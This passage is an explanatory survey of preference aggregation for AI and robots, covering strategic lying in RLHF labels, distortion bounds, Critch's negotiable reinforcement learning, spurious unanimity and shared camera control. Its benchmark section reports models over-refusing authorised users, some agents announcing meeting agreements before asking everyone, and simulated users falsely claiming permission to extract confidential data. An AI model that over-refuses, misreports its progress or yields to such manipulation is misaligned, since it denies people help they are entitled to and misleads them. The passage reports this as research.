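To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable.) It has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that is very likely to contain the weights the rater acted on.
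3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median across raters of the weight on each feature.
4. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any of these medians would give it, and choose the policy for which this figure is highest.

Taking the median of raters' weights makes the result less sensitive to exaggeration. Suppose three raters put weights of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5 on technical detail. The median is 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 even if the first rater claims a weight of 5. That rater could change the median only by claiming a weight below 0.2, which would move it further from 0.8.

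The algorithm also requires the average feature values of the available policies to fill a box, so that the system can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. Each feature becomes a separate majority vote between two outcomes, a case in which Gibbard's theorems do not rule out honest voting.

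Without the box, Ana can again gain by lying. Suppose the only available answers are A and B, with the same features as before. Ana's weights are now (1, 0.4), Ben's are (0, 1) and Carla's are (0.6, 0). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so the algorithm values A at 0.5 and B at 0.45 and picks A. If Ana claims not to care about plain language, the second median falls to 0 and the algorithm picks B, which is worth 0.75 to her, while A is worth 0.7. Real answers often involve such trade-offs, since more technical detail usually makes an answer harder to read.

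If the box assumption holds and the algorithm knows the weights that raters report, honesty is always a best strategy. With weights estimated from labels, an error can flip the sign of a median and create a small reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from lying ≤ c·κᵢ·√((d + log(N/δ)) / n)

Here c is a constant, and κᵢ is larger when rater i's comparisons give less information about some of the possible policies. The bound requires good data about every possible policy, because a rater's lie could steer training towards any of them. Similar bounds usually require good data only about the best policy.

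If everyone is honest, the loss of average welfare is at most

c·√(d·log(N/δ) / N) + c·N·κ\*·√((d + log(N/δ)) / n)

where κ\* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as raters join, but the second grows. Keeping the second term constant with ten times as many raters takes about 100 times as many labels from each of them.

The first term depends on the median weight approaching the mean as the number of raters grows. This happens if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60 per cent of raters put a weight of −0.1 on humour and 40 per cent put a weight of 1 on it. The mean is 0.34, so the group would gain most from as much humour as possible. The median is −0.1, so the algorithm removes as much humour as it can, however many raters there are. Like the rankings in the previous section, a median largely ignores how strongly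 people feel. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results but don't test the algorithm on a language model.

### Raters have little at stake

A rater resembles a demonstrator whose demonstration weight β is close to zero. Ben lost a staple by misleading the workshop robot, but a contractor who marks the worse of two answers as better loses nothing, because the pay is the same and somebody else wrote the prompt. If the contractor cares about the result at all, it is only because of how the model will behave later.

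Many contractors may have no reason to lie in their ratings, since they won't use the model and are among thousands of raters. They may also have no incentive to read the answers carefully. The people most likely to mislead the system are those who care how it will answer others, such as campaigners who rate its answers on political questions.

Developers could give raters a reason to label honestly by collecting labels from real use. Suppose an email program shows Ana two drafts and sends the one she picks. If the better draft is worth 0.1 more to her, she loses 0.1 by picking the other. Suppose also that she will use the trained model 1,000 times, that each use is worth at most 1 to her, and that her label has a one in 10,000 chance of changing how the model is trained. She then expects to gain at most 0.1 from lying, which is no more than she loses. In a large group, each person has so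 little influence on training that even a small loss can outweigh the expected gain from lying. The calculation changes if many people coordinate their labels.

Stakes like these would also change what the labels measure. Ana would pick the draft that suits her, even if it misled the recipient. Someone who asks for instructions to make a weapon has an incentive to pick the answer that provides them, so personal stakes would bias safety labels towards harmful answers. If labels come only from use, heavy users supply most of them.

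Paying raters in ways that reward honesty would avoid some of these problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals for doing this, but think payments are often impractical. They also describe a scheme that gives more influence to raters who prove accurate over time. This makes sense for questions with a correct answer, but it could penalise an honest minority when people want different things.

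Raters in ordinary RLHF have to predict what an answer will do for them. They may also misjudge this, and a model can then learn to make a good impression instead of being useful. *RLHS* (2025) presents a method that simulates the consequences of an answer before asking raters to judge it, and reports better results than methods without this hindsight. The method gives raters better information but does not penalise them for lying.

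### How far training can fall short

Even honest labels can lead to poor results for the group. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how poor these results can be. They assume that each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and compares answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with reliability λ. They again measure distortion, this time applied to average utility.

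If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

Suppose λ is 5. One user in five values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When A is compared with another answer, the first group chooses A 99 per cent of the time and the second group 38 per cent, so A wins about half its comparisons overall. The labels look as though nobody has a preference, yet A is worth 0.2 on average and each of the other answers only 0.08. More labels of the same kind would not reveal this difference. With many answers to choose from, a method that relies on these labels has almost no chance of finding A, so its distortion is about 2.5.

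For ordinary RLHF without the penalty for changing the model, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of this expression:

| Reliability λ | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case for RLHF lies between the two columns and is at least about λ for large λ. More reliable raters make the problem worse because they make fewer revealing mistakes. These limits do not grow with the number of options, unlike the bounds for rankings.

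With the penalty, the worst case grows exponentially in λ. In an example based on the proof, users compare three answers. Almost everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but two users in 10,000 value only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. With λ = 10, both A and B almost always lose to C, but the users who value only B give it slightly more wins than A, so B scores higher. If the original model almost never produces C, the penalty keeps the trained model from switching to C. The model then chooses B over A, although A is worth 500 times as much to the average user.

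This case depends on raters comparing answers very different from those the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons use the model's own answers, which would be a more informative test of common practice. If one answer in a pair can be selected based on the other, the distortion has no upper limit.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy whose answers raters would prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. In the example with five raters, that policy would always give the long answer, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. Sometimes the majority preferences form a cycle, with long beating medium, medium beating short and short beating long. The policy then gives each of the three answers some of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff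 in Reward Learning* cites a result that at least one such cycle in the data becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, with or without the penalty. This is a good reason to prefer Nash learning when developers know little about their users, but RLHF is better for some groups. If the three raters who like the long answer best only slightly prefer it to the medium one, RLHF's compromise gives all five raters together more welfare.

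A good average result can also hide poor results for one group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the optimal bound to every group in a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. The number of labels their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. The method had lower distortion than Nash learning in every group tested, both on human ratings of coffee and on ratings generated by a language model.

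Asking each rater for a second comparison may also help. One comparison per person can't distinguish a group that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions on people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population. Developers could then optimise for any social welfare function they chose. How long a rater takes to decide may also indicate how close the choice was, although a rater who knew this could easily fake the timing.

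All these methods treat raters as the only people who shape the model, but developers also filter its training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a company and the public taking turns filtering a model's outputs over many rounds of retraining. If their favourite outputs don't overlap, the company's choices determine which outputs survive, and the public can only choose among those.

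### Agents that take instructions from several users

A trained model may also have to serve several people in the same conversation. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models on this. It describes the general task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. But the tests fix the rules and weights in advance, so the models do not have to infer or weigh preferences.

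Yang and colleagues tested models through interfaces that have no separate place for each user, so they put everyone's messages into a single user message with names attached. They set three kinds of task. In the first, a model receives conflicting requests from people of different rank, such as a chief executive who wants to halt a project and an engineer who wants to continue it. It must choose which requests to accept and then carry them out. In the second, the model guards confidential information that only some users may see. In the third, it schedules a meeting by asking people when they are free. Another language model played the users in the second and third tasks.

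| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

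All scores are out of 100. The first counts it as an error when the model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.

Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted than when they agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent, and that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 per cent. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell only from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent.

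A model can get a high privacy score by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed almost nothing to people who weren't entitled to the information, but it often failed to help those who were. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. In the scheduling task, GLM-5.3 succeeded 85.2 per cent of the time when people revealed their full availability at the start, and 75 per cent when they revealed only part of it. Some weaker models announced an agreement before asking everyone.

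Yang and colleagues asked human annotators to rate 60 of the access and scheduling cases, and the average plausibility score was 4.18 out of 5. This is evidence that the situations are realistic, but real colleagues may behave differently from simulated ones. The researchers ranked users by seniority only for the test, and they warn against treating the ranking as a recommendation.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) examines a related problem, in which an agent represents one person in dealings with others who may press it to act against that person. The 13 models tested showed a trade-off between leaking the person's information and refusing legitimate requests. Special instructions reduced the rate of harmful behaviour to 19.4 per cent for a Claude Sonnet model. Neither these instructions nor further training removed the trade-off, because each only shifted models from one kind of error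 towards the other.

Some simulated users in the study by Yang and colleagues tried to get confidential information by falsely claiming permission. Such a claim is as easy to make as a false label, and a model that receives only text can't verify who is making it. Yang and colleagues recommend checking permissions outside the model. Like partial verification in mechanism design, these checks make certain lies impossible. They can establish whether someone may see the salary database, but not how much that person cares about the outcome of a disagreement.

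## People who disagree about facts as well as goals

The methods described so far assume that people agree on what the robot's actions will lead to and differ only in how much they like the results. But Ana may expect the next big order to be for paperclips while Ben expects staples, or they may disagree about whether a cheap wire will bend. A robot that serves both has to decide whose expectations to act on.

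### Harsanyi's theorem

A well-known argument for maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities also assumes shared beliefs. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a society that chooses among lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. He assumed that society and each of its members rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. It follows that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004, *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*). The theorem does not determine the size of the weights, and choosing them requires some way of comparing utilities between people.

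*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the theorem for machines. A robot's policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would give one person more expected reward without giving somebody else less. If the people share beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of their rewards. In the workshop's original choice between 90 paperclips, 90 staples and 50 of each, with Ana's and Ben's weights adding up to 1, the mixed batch is best if Ana's weight is between about 0.21 and 0.37. The robot makes only paperclips if her weight is higher and only staples if it is lower.

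### Weights that follow predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that when people's beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal robot must judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. It must also shift weight over time towards the people whose beliefs have better predicted what it observes.

The proof starts by plotting each policy as a point, with Ana's expected reward on one axis and Ben's on the other. Each of them calculates the expectation with their own probabilities. The robot can toss a coin to choose between two policies, so every point on the straight line between two available points is available too. The region of available points therefore has no dents, and a straight line touches it at any Pareto-optimal point. The slope of that line gives weights v₁ and v₂ for which the policy maximises

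v₁E₁[R₁] + v₂E₂[R₂]

where E₁ is the average according to Ana's beliefs and E₂ the average according to Ben's.

Now suppose the robot observes something, o, and then picks an action a. Ana gave this observation a probability of P₁(o) and Ben gave it P₂(o). The weighted sum splits into one part for each possible observation:

v₁P₁(o)·E₁[R₁ | o, a] + v₂P₂(o)·E₂[R₂ | o, a]

The robot can choose a different action after each observation, so it maximises each part separately. Once it has seen o, it therefore acts as if person i had a weight of vᵢPᵢ(o) instead of vᵢ. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to one gives

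new vᵢ = vᵢPᵢ(o) / (v₁P₁(o) + v₂P₂(o))

If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and Ana gave the observation a probability of 0.9 and Ben 0.1, multiplying each weight by the probability gives 0.45 and 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If Ana again gave a second observation 0.9 and Ben 0.1, her weight would rise to about 0.99. If those probabilities were reversed, both weights would return to 0.5. Observations to which they gave the same probability leave the weights unchanged, so people with identical beliefs keep fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The same rule works for any number of people and steps.

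The formula looks like Bayes' rule, which is used to revise the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence, but the formula also changes whose wishes the robot serves.

### A bet over a cake

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Ana and Ben. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Ana is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour.

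| The robot's plan | Ana expects | Ben expects | Total they will actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always halve the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Give Ana a red cake and Ben a green one | 27 | 27 | 30 |
| Always give Ana the cake | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Ana and Ben both prefer the plan that depends on colour to an equal split, because each expects to get the whole cake. A robot with shifting weights carries out this plan. After it sees red, its weights are 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben, so it values giving Ana the whole cake at 27, halving it at 20 and giving it to Ben at 3.

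A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum would not follow this plan. It would always give Ana the whole cake if her weight were above two thirds, give it to Ben if her weight were below one third, and halve it if her weight were in between. Critch shows that no such robot can give both people an expected utility of 27, even when two options tie.

Disagreement does not always lead to a bet. If Ana and Ben were only 60 per cent sure of their colours, each would expect 18 from the bet, so both would prefer half the cake. The updated weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would halve the cake whatever its colour.

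In the original example, Ana expects her weight after the observation to average 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and Ben expects the same for his. The weights always add up to one, so Ana and Ben can't both be right. Critch assumes that each knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their own mind. If Ana thought that Ben had seen the cake, she would want to learn what he knew, and might give up some of her weight in exchange.

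The agreement also has to be binding, because once the robot has seen a green cake, Ana would rather go back to halving it. Pareto optimality doesn't make the agreement fair, since always giving Ana the cake would also be Pareto optimal. The people set the initial weights by bargaining, and each will compare any offer with what they could get without an agreement.

Weights can also shift when a disagreement affects the work itself. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the cheap wire is good, while Ben thinks the chance is 90 per cent. They agree that one staple in ten bends if the wire is good and six in ten if it is bad. Ana therefore puts the chance of a bent staple at 50 per cent, and Ben puts it at 15 per cent. If the first staple bends, Ben's estimate of the chance that the wire is good falls to 60 per cent, and the robot uses this figure to judge what is good for him.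 His weight also falls, from 0.5 to 0.23.

If the wire is bad, both of them will be sure of it after enough staples. Their predictions then match and the weights stop changing, with Ben's at about one ninth. He has corrected his mistake, but the robot will keep giving his wishes less weight in everything it does, including work that doesn't involve wire.

### Negotiable reinforcement learning

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a robot that shifts weights in this way. They used a technique from Critch's proof to turn a problem with two people into a problem with one. The robot plans as if a hidden coin toss had decided how the world works and what it should aim for. If the coin landed heads, the world works as the first person believes and only that person's reward counts, and if it landed tails, the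 same is true of the second person. The probability the robot gives to each outcome is the corresponding person's weight. Ordinary planning methods for uncertain environments can then find a Pareto-optimal policy.

Desai and colleagues tested the robot in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simulated grid on which moves may slip. The first person wanted the robot to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves would fail 20 per cent of the time. When moves in fact always succeeded, the robot set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Under the second person's beliefs, eight successes in a row had a probability of about 0.17 (0.8⁸), so the ratio of the two people's weights had by then shifted about sixfold in the first person's favour.

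In a world where the robot could slip, its first move failed. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight immediately fell to zero, and no later observation could have restored it. Designers could prevent this by requiring every stated belief to give each possible observation a probability above zero.

Desai and colleagues also examined when the losing person would realise they were losing, since that person might then try to end the arrangement. They ran 100 simulations from each position the robot reached, using the losing person's beliefs. In the world without slips, the second person's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned, then dropped sharply. In the world with slips, the first person's expected reward fell after one move.

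These experiments confirm that the method works as the theorem predicts, but they cover only one small environment and involve no real people. In the reviews that the conference NIPS published with the paper (2018), one reviewer doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough or would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer result. Another pointed out that the robot does no reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because it receives complete models of the world in advance and only has to plan.

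People can still gain by lying about their beliefs under this method, although that second reviewer suggested that it removes the problem of cheating, since people gain weight by supplying a model that explains the observations well. In the cake example, suppose Ana claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.83 and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.36 instead of 0.1, which is enough for the robot to halve the cake. By her real beliefs she expects 29 instead of 27, while Ben expects only 18, less than he would get from an equal split. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that his theorem leaves unsolved.

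### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even when everybody is honest, people may agree on a choice only because their beliefs conflict, and this is an objection to giving them what they agree on. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. One group hopes that foreign goods and habits will replace the old way of life, and expects the bridge to make this happen. The other group treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it. A preference counts because of the reasons behind it, and here the two groups' reasons contradict each other.

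Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths. Both can believe this, though at least one must be wrong. The duel has a total value of −4 whoever wins.

The cake bet has the same flaw. It gives Ana and Ben a total of 30 whatever the colour, while an equal split would give them 40. They accept the loss only because each expects the other to bear it.

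Critch would defend the bets on practical grounds. He wants shared machines to be attractive enough that people, companies or states do not build competing ones, and he especially worries about an arms race between states. Each person uses their own beliefs to decide whether to join, so a robot that refuses bets both people want gives them less reason to share it. The criticism from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler is also limited to the claim that the gentlemen's agreement does not justify the duel. They do not say that society should forbid it.

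This reply is convincing when people understand a bet and want to make it. It is less convincing when a robot settles bets on everything it observes. Ben might be willing to bet a cake on its colour, but not his influence over the workshop on the quality of some wire. People with less access to information would also tend to lose influence, although their needs are no smaller. Designers could set a minimum for each person's weight, but the robot would then have to refuse some bets that everyone would have accepted.

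Mongin extends his objection to cases without uncertainty. Everybody may know that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make people more comfortable, while one group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second. He considers their agreement on the bridge spurious too. That seems too strict, because many ordinary compromises work this way. If Ana likes pins for their colour and Ben likes them for their strength, neither is mistaken, and the robot has good reason to make pins.

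### Combining beliefs separately from goals

A robot could instead form one set of beliefs for the group and keep the weights on people's rewards fixed. But Mongin proved in 1995 that such a robot generally can't also adopt every preference the whole group shares, unless one person dictates the group's beliefs or its goals. Critch's robot avoids the problem because the imaginary coin toss ties each person's beliefs to that person's goals.

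Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid it by requiring the group to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities. A robot that followed this rule with equal weights would halve the cake.

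In the wire example, with equal weights, the group's initial probability that the wire is good is 0.55. After one bent staple it falls to 0.17, and Ana's opinion makes up 77 per cent of the average. Her weight grows by the same amount under Critch's approach, but here the change applies only to questions of fact, and Ben's wishes still count for half.

Averaging people's probabilities can give a badly wrong answer when they have seen different evidence. Mongin describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white and both people draw white. Each is asked for the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Each knows their own ball was white, so the total is even only if the other person drew white too, and each answers 10 per cent. The average is also 10 per cent, but anyone who hears both answers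 can work out that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related criticism, that the rule proposed by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler can commit society to preferences that everyone would give up if they pooled their private information. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people whose beliefs are vague, in that they hold a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. It proves that a counterpart of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting these people's tastes even if they all hold the same set.

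Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that does not require the group to have beliefs of its own. A change passes if everyone affected prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails because no probability p of red makes both 30p and 30(1 − p) greater than 20.

Many deals between people who disagree pass the test. In one example, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90 per cent chance of making $10 million but does not want to risk the $1 million it needs. An investor thinks the chance is only 30 per cent, but he is willing to put up the money for half the profit because he expects to gain $0.8 million on average. The deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed on either figure. A workshop robot could use the same test to carry out plans that share risks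 and refuse pure bets.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

All these methods start from stated beliefs and preferences. A robot that has to infer both from behaviour may mistake one for the other. If Ben makes staples from cheap wire because he expects it to hold, a robot that assumes he shares Ana's opinion of the wire will conclude that he doesn't mind bent staples, and may keep making them for him.

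Under the noisy-choice model, behaviour depends on expected reward, which is calculated by multiplying probabilities by values. Suppose clips are useful to Ana only if an order for them arrives. She may think the order 90 per cent likely and value the clips at 0.4 if it comes, or think it 60 per cent likely and value them at 0.6. The expected reward is 0.36 in both cases, so she behaves the same way, and the robot can't learn which case it faces by watching her for longer. It also needs to know λ, her reliability.

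This ambiguity is less serious than it looks for a robot with shifting weights. Suppose the order arrives, and the robot can make either clips for Ana or something worth 0.5 to Ben, who had given the order a probability of 0.3. With equal initial weights, the clips count for 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18 if Ana's probability was 0.9 and her value is 0.4, and for 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 if both are 0.6. Ben's option counts for 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075, so the robot makes clips either way. It needs only the product of Ana's probability and value, which her behaviour reveals.

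A robot with fixed weights on rewards needs to separate people's beliefs from their values. Now that the order has arrived, it should make clips if they are worth 0.6 to Ana and serve Ben if they are worth only 0.4. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test also requires knowing people's values. They argue that it needs no information about beliefs, but they have in mind cases such as investment funds, where regulators could fix the utility function in advance. Nobody fixes one for the users of a household robot. Answering the spurious unanimity objection therefore makes the robot's inference problem harder.

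Offering bets with the same prize on both sides can help separate a person's beliefs from her values. The robot could let Ana choose between winning a prize if the cake is red and entering a random draw that gives her a 60 per cent chance of the same prize. However much she likes the prize, she should pick the draw only if she thinks red is less than 60 per cent likely. This works only if the prize is worth the same to her whether the cake is red or green. For example, a box of clips would be a poor prize for a bet on whether an order for clips will arrive, because the box would be worth less to her if the order arrived.

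Real bets also give Ana a reason to be honest, much as operating the robot does. To appear to think red and green equally likely, she would have to choose the draw, which she believes would lower her chance of the prize from 90 to 60 per cent. Her lie about the cake gained her 2, so she would lose by lying if the prize were worth more than about 6.7 to her.

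## A camera, a desktop and a game steered by many users at once

For more than twenty years, engineers have built systems that many people steer at once over the internet. In most of them, users draw frames, press keys or cast votes, and a fixed rule turns their inputs into one command without inferring anybody's reward function. A few attracted enough users to show how people behave when they share a controller.

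### One camera and many requested frames

ShareCam, built in the early 2000s, is a webcam that can pan, tilt and zoom but show only one view at a time. *Efficient Algorithms for Shared Camera Control* describes how each user draws a rectangle around what they want to see and the server chooses the frame that best satisfies everybody.

In a student report on the same problem, 孙 (2005) lists three objections to taking turns, which would be simpler: only one person is active at any moment, a malicious user can do anything during their turn, and few people will wait when there are many users. The wait is also a problem for the proposal by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, because their plurality rule can easily need more than 20 turns per person. With 100 users and ten-second turns, that would take nearly six hours.

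Song, van der Stappen and Goldberg (2004), in *Exact and Distributed Algorithms for Collaborative Camera Control*, measure a user's satisfaction by *intersection over maximum*, or IOM. If r is the rectangle the user requested and f is the frame the camera shows, then

IOM(r, f) = area(r ∩ f) / max(area(r), area(f))

The score is the area shared by the frame and the requested rectangle, divided by the area of the larger of the two. It is 1 if the frame matches the request exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. A frame that is too small loses points for cutting off part of the request, and one that is too large loses points for showing the requested area in less detail. For example, a frame that contains the request but has twice its area scores one half.

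The system picks the frame with the highest total score. This is the sum rule with each request's score capped at 1, so a user who badly needs a view counts for no more than one who is only curious.

Suppose Ana and Ben each request a one-metre square on the workshop wall, and Ben's square starts half a metre to the right of Ana's, so half of each square overlaps the other. This example ignores the fixed ratio of width to height in a real camera's frame.

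| Frame | Ana's score | Ben's score | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's square | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A rectangle around both squares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| A square halfway between the two | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

If the camera could only copy a request or frame both, copying would give the higher sum and framing both would give the higher minimum. But it can also show the square in between, which is at least as good under either rule. This square and Ana's have the same sum, so the designers need a way to break ties under the sum rule.

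With a third user, the two rules disagree even when every frame is available. If Carla requests the same square as Ana, using that square gives a total of 2.5 but leaves Ben with 0.5. A square between theirs and Ben's gives each user 0.75, for a total of 2.25.

### Finding the best frame

For N users and a camera with Z zoom levels, Song, van der Stappen and Goldberg give an exact algorithm that runs in O(N²Z) time. The shape of the IOM score suggests how to search this quickly:

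1. Fix a zoom level, which sets the size of the frame. As the frame slides sideways across one request, their overlap rises at a constant rate, stays level, then falls at a constant rate. A graph of that user's score has at most four corners, so a graph of the total has at most 4N.
2. A graph made of straight pieces reaches its highest value at a corner. The search therefore needs to consider only 4N horizontal positions and, by the same reasoning, 4N vertical ones.
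3. Take one horizontal position and move the frame through the vertical positions in order. Each corner changes the slope of only one user's score, so the computer can update the total without adding up all N scores again.
4. Repeat this for every horizontal position and zoom level, and keep the best frame.

This takes about 16N²Z updates, or 1.6 million for 100 users and ten zoom levels. The users' computers can share the work. In the published version, each user's computer needs O(NZ) time and the server needs O(N log N + NZ).

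Sharing the work gives users another way to cheat, because someone's computer could return a false result. The server can recalculate the score of any frame it receives, which takes about N steps, but it would not detect that a user's computer had found a better frame but not sent it.

Song, Pashkevich and Goldberg (2003), in *ShareCam part II*, give up exactness for speed by trying only camera frames on a grid. This takes O(N/ε³) time, where N is the number of users and ε is the permitted error. Halving the error takes eight times as long, but doubling the number of users only doubles the time, compared with quadrupling it for the exact method. Users' computers can share the work, and in experiments the results worsened only gradually when some computers failed to finish their part.

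The same problem arises with commercial satellites that can point their cameras at customers' requests. *Exact algorithms for single frame selection on multiaxis Satellites* (Song, Van der Stappen and Goldberg, 2006) shows how to choose the frame that maximises revenue, and extends the exact method to continuous zoom in O(N³) time. *Approximate and Distributed Algorithms for a Collaboratively Controlled Robotic Webcam* (Song, 2009) describes cameras that respond to motion detectors as well as people, and also covers requests that are not rectangular.

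### When a false request pays

All these algorithms find the best frame for the requests they receive. Small examples show that a user can sometimes gain by requesting a frame other than the one they want, depending on how the requests are spread out.

Suppose Ana, Carla and Ben want frames one metre wide and equally high, starting 0, 0.2 and 0.5 metres along the wall. Every centimetre between a user's request and the camera's frame lowers that user's welfare by 0.01. Total welfare is highest at the median request, which is Carla's. If Ben exaggerates by requesting a frame that starts at 0.9 metres, Carla's request is still the median and the camera doesn't move. The same kind of exaggeration worked on a robot that averaged people's demonstrations.

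Exaggerating a request would also work on a camera that maximised the minimum score. With only Ana and Ben, if both report honestly, the frame starts at 0.25 metres and each scores 0.75. If Ben instead requests 0.9 metres, the frame starts at 0.45 metres, which raises his true score to 0.95 and lowers Ana's to 0.55.

The sum rule can reward a user for misstating their request when some requests are too far apart to overlap. Suppose a fourth colleague, Dan, joins. Ana's frame starts at 0 metres, Dan's at 0.3, Ben's at 2 and Carla's at 2.5. The best frame on the left has a total score of 1.7 and the best on the right has 1.5, so the camera shows the left and Carla sees nothing she asked for. If Carla copies Ben's request, the right scores 2, and the camera moves there and shows her half of what she wanted.

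As in the three-way vote, Carla has abandoned her favourite to help her second choice win. When no two different requests overlap, the sum rule is a plurality vote in which each request counts as a vote for its own frame. A false request also does Carla no harm, unlike a false turn at the controls of the workshop robot, because she gets no view of her own while she makes it. She does need a good idea of what the others have requested, which she would get from an interface that displays everybody's rectangles.

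### A person with a camera, and an audience that votes

The Tele-Actor extends shared control from pointing a camera to deciding where it goes. *The Tele-Actor System* (Song, 2009) describes a skilled person who carries a camera through a remote place and acts on the collective decisions of an online audience. Audience members choose by marking regions of interest in images from the camera.

*Collaborative Tele-directing*, by Donath, Spiegel and colleagues, describes a closely related interface in more detail. The interface shows live video from a person called the Actor. When a vote begins, the video pauses, and anyone in the audience can move a coloured square onto the still image and type a goal, such as "go down the stairs". The goal appears inside a circle, and others vote for it by moving their squares into the circle. People may post several goals but can vote for only one at a time.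 After a set period, the Actor receives the goal with the most votes.

ShareCam can calculate how well any frame suits a user from a single rectangle, because its designers decided how satisfaction depends on the overlap between the two. No such formula exists for actions such as going down the stairs or opening a door. The audience therefore has to propose the options as well as choose among them, and a vote shows only which proposal each person backed.

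The designers also had to keep people involved. The Tele-Actor's scoring system rewarded active participation. In the interface by Donath and colleagues, each person starts with a limited number of points and receives more over time. People spend points to post a goal, cast a vote or change a vote, and anyone who posted or voted for the winning goal gets a bonus. These rules were meant to discourage frivolous proposals and help the group settle on a goal quickly.

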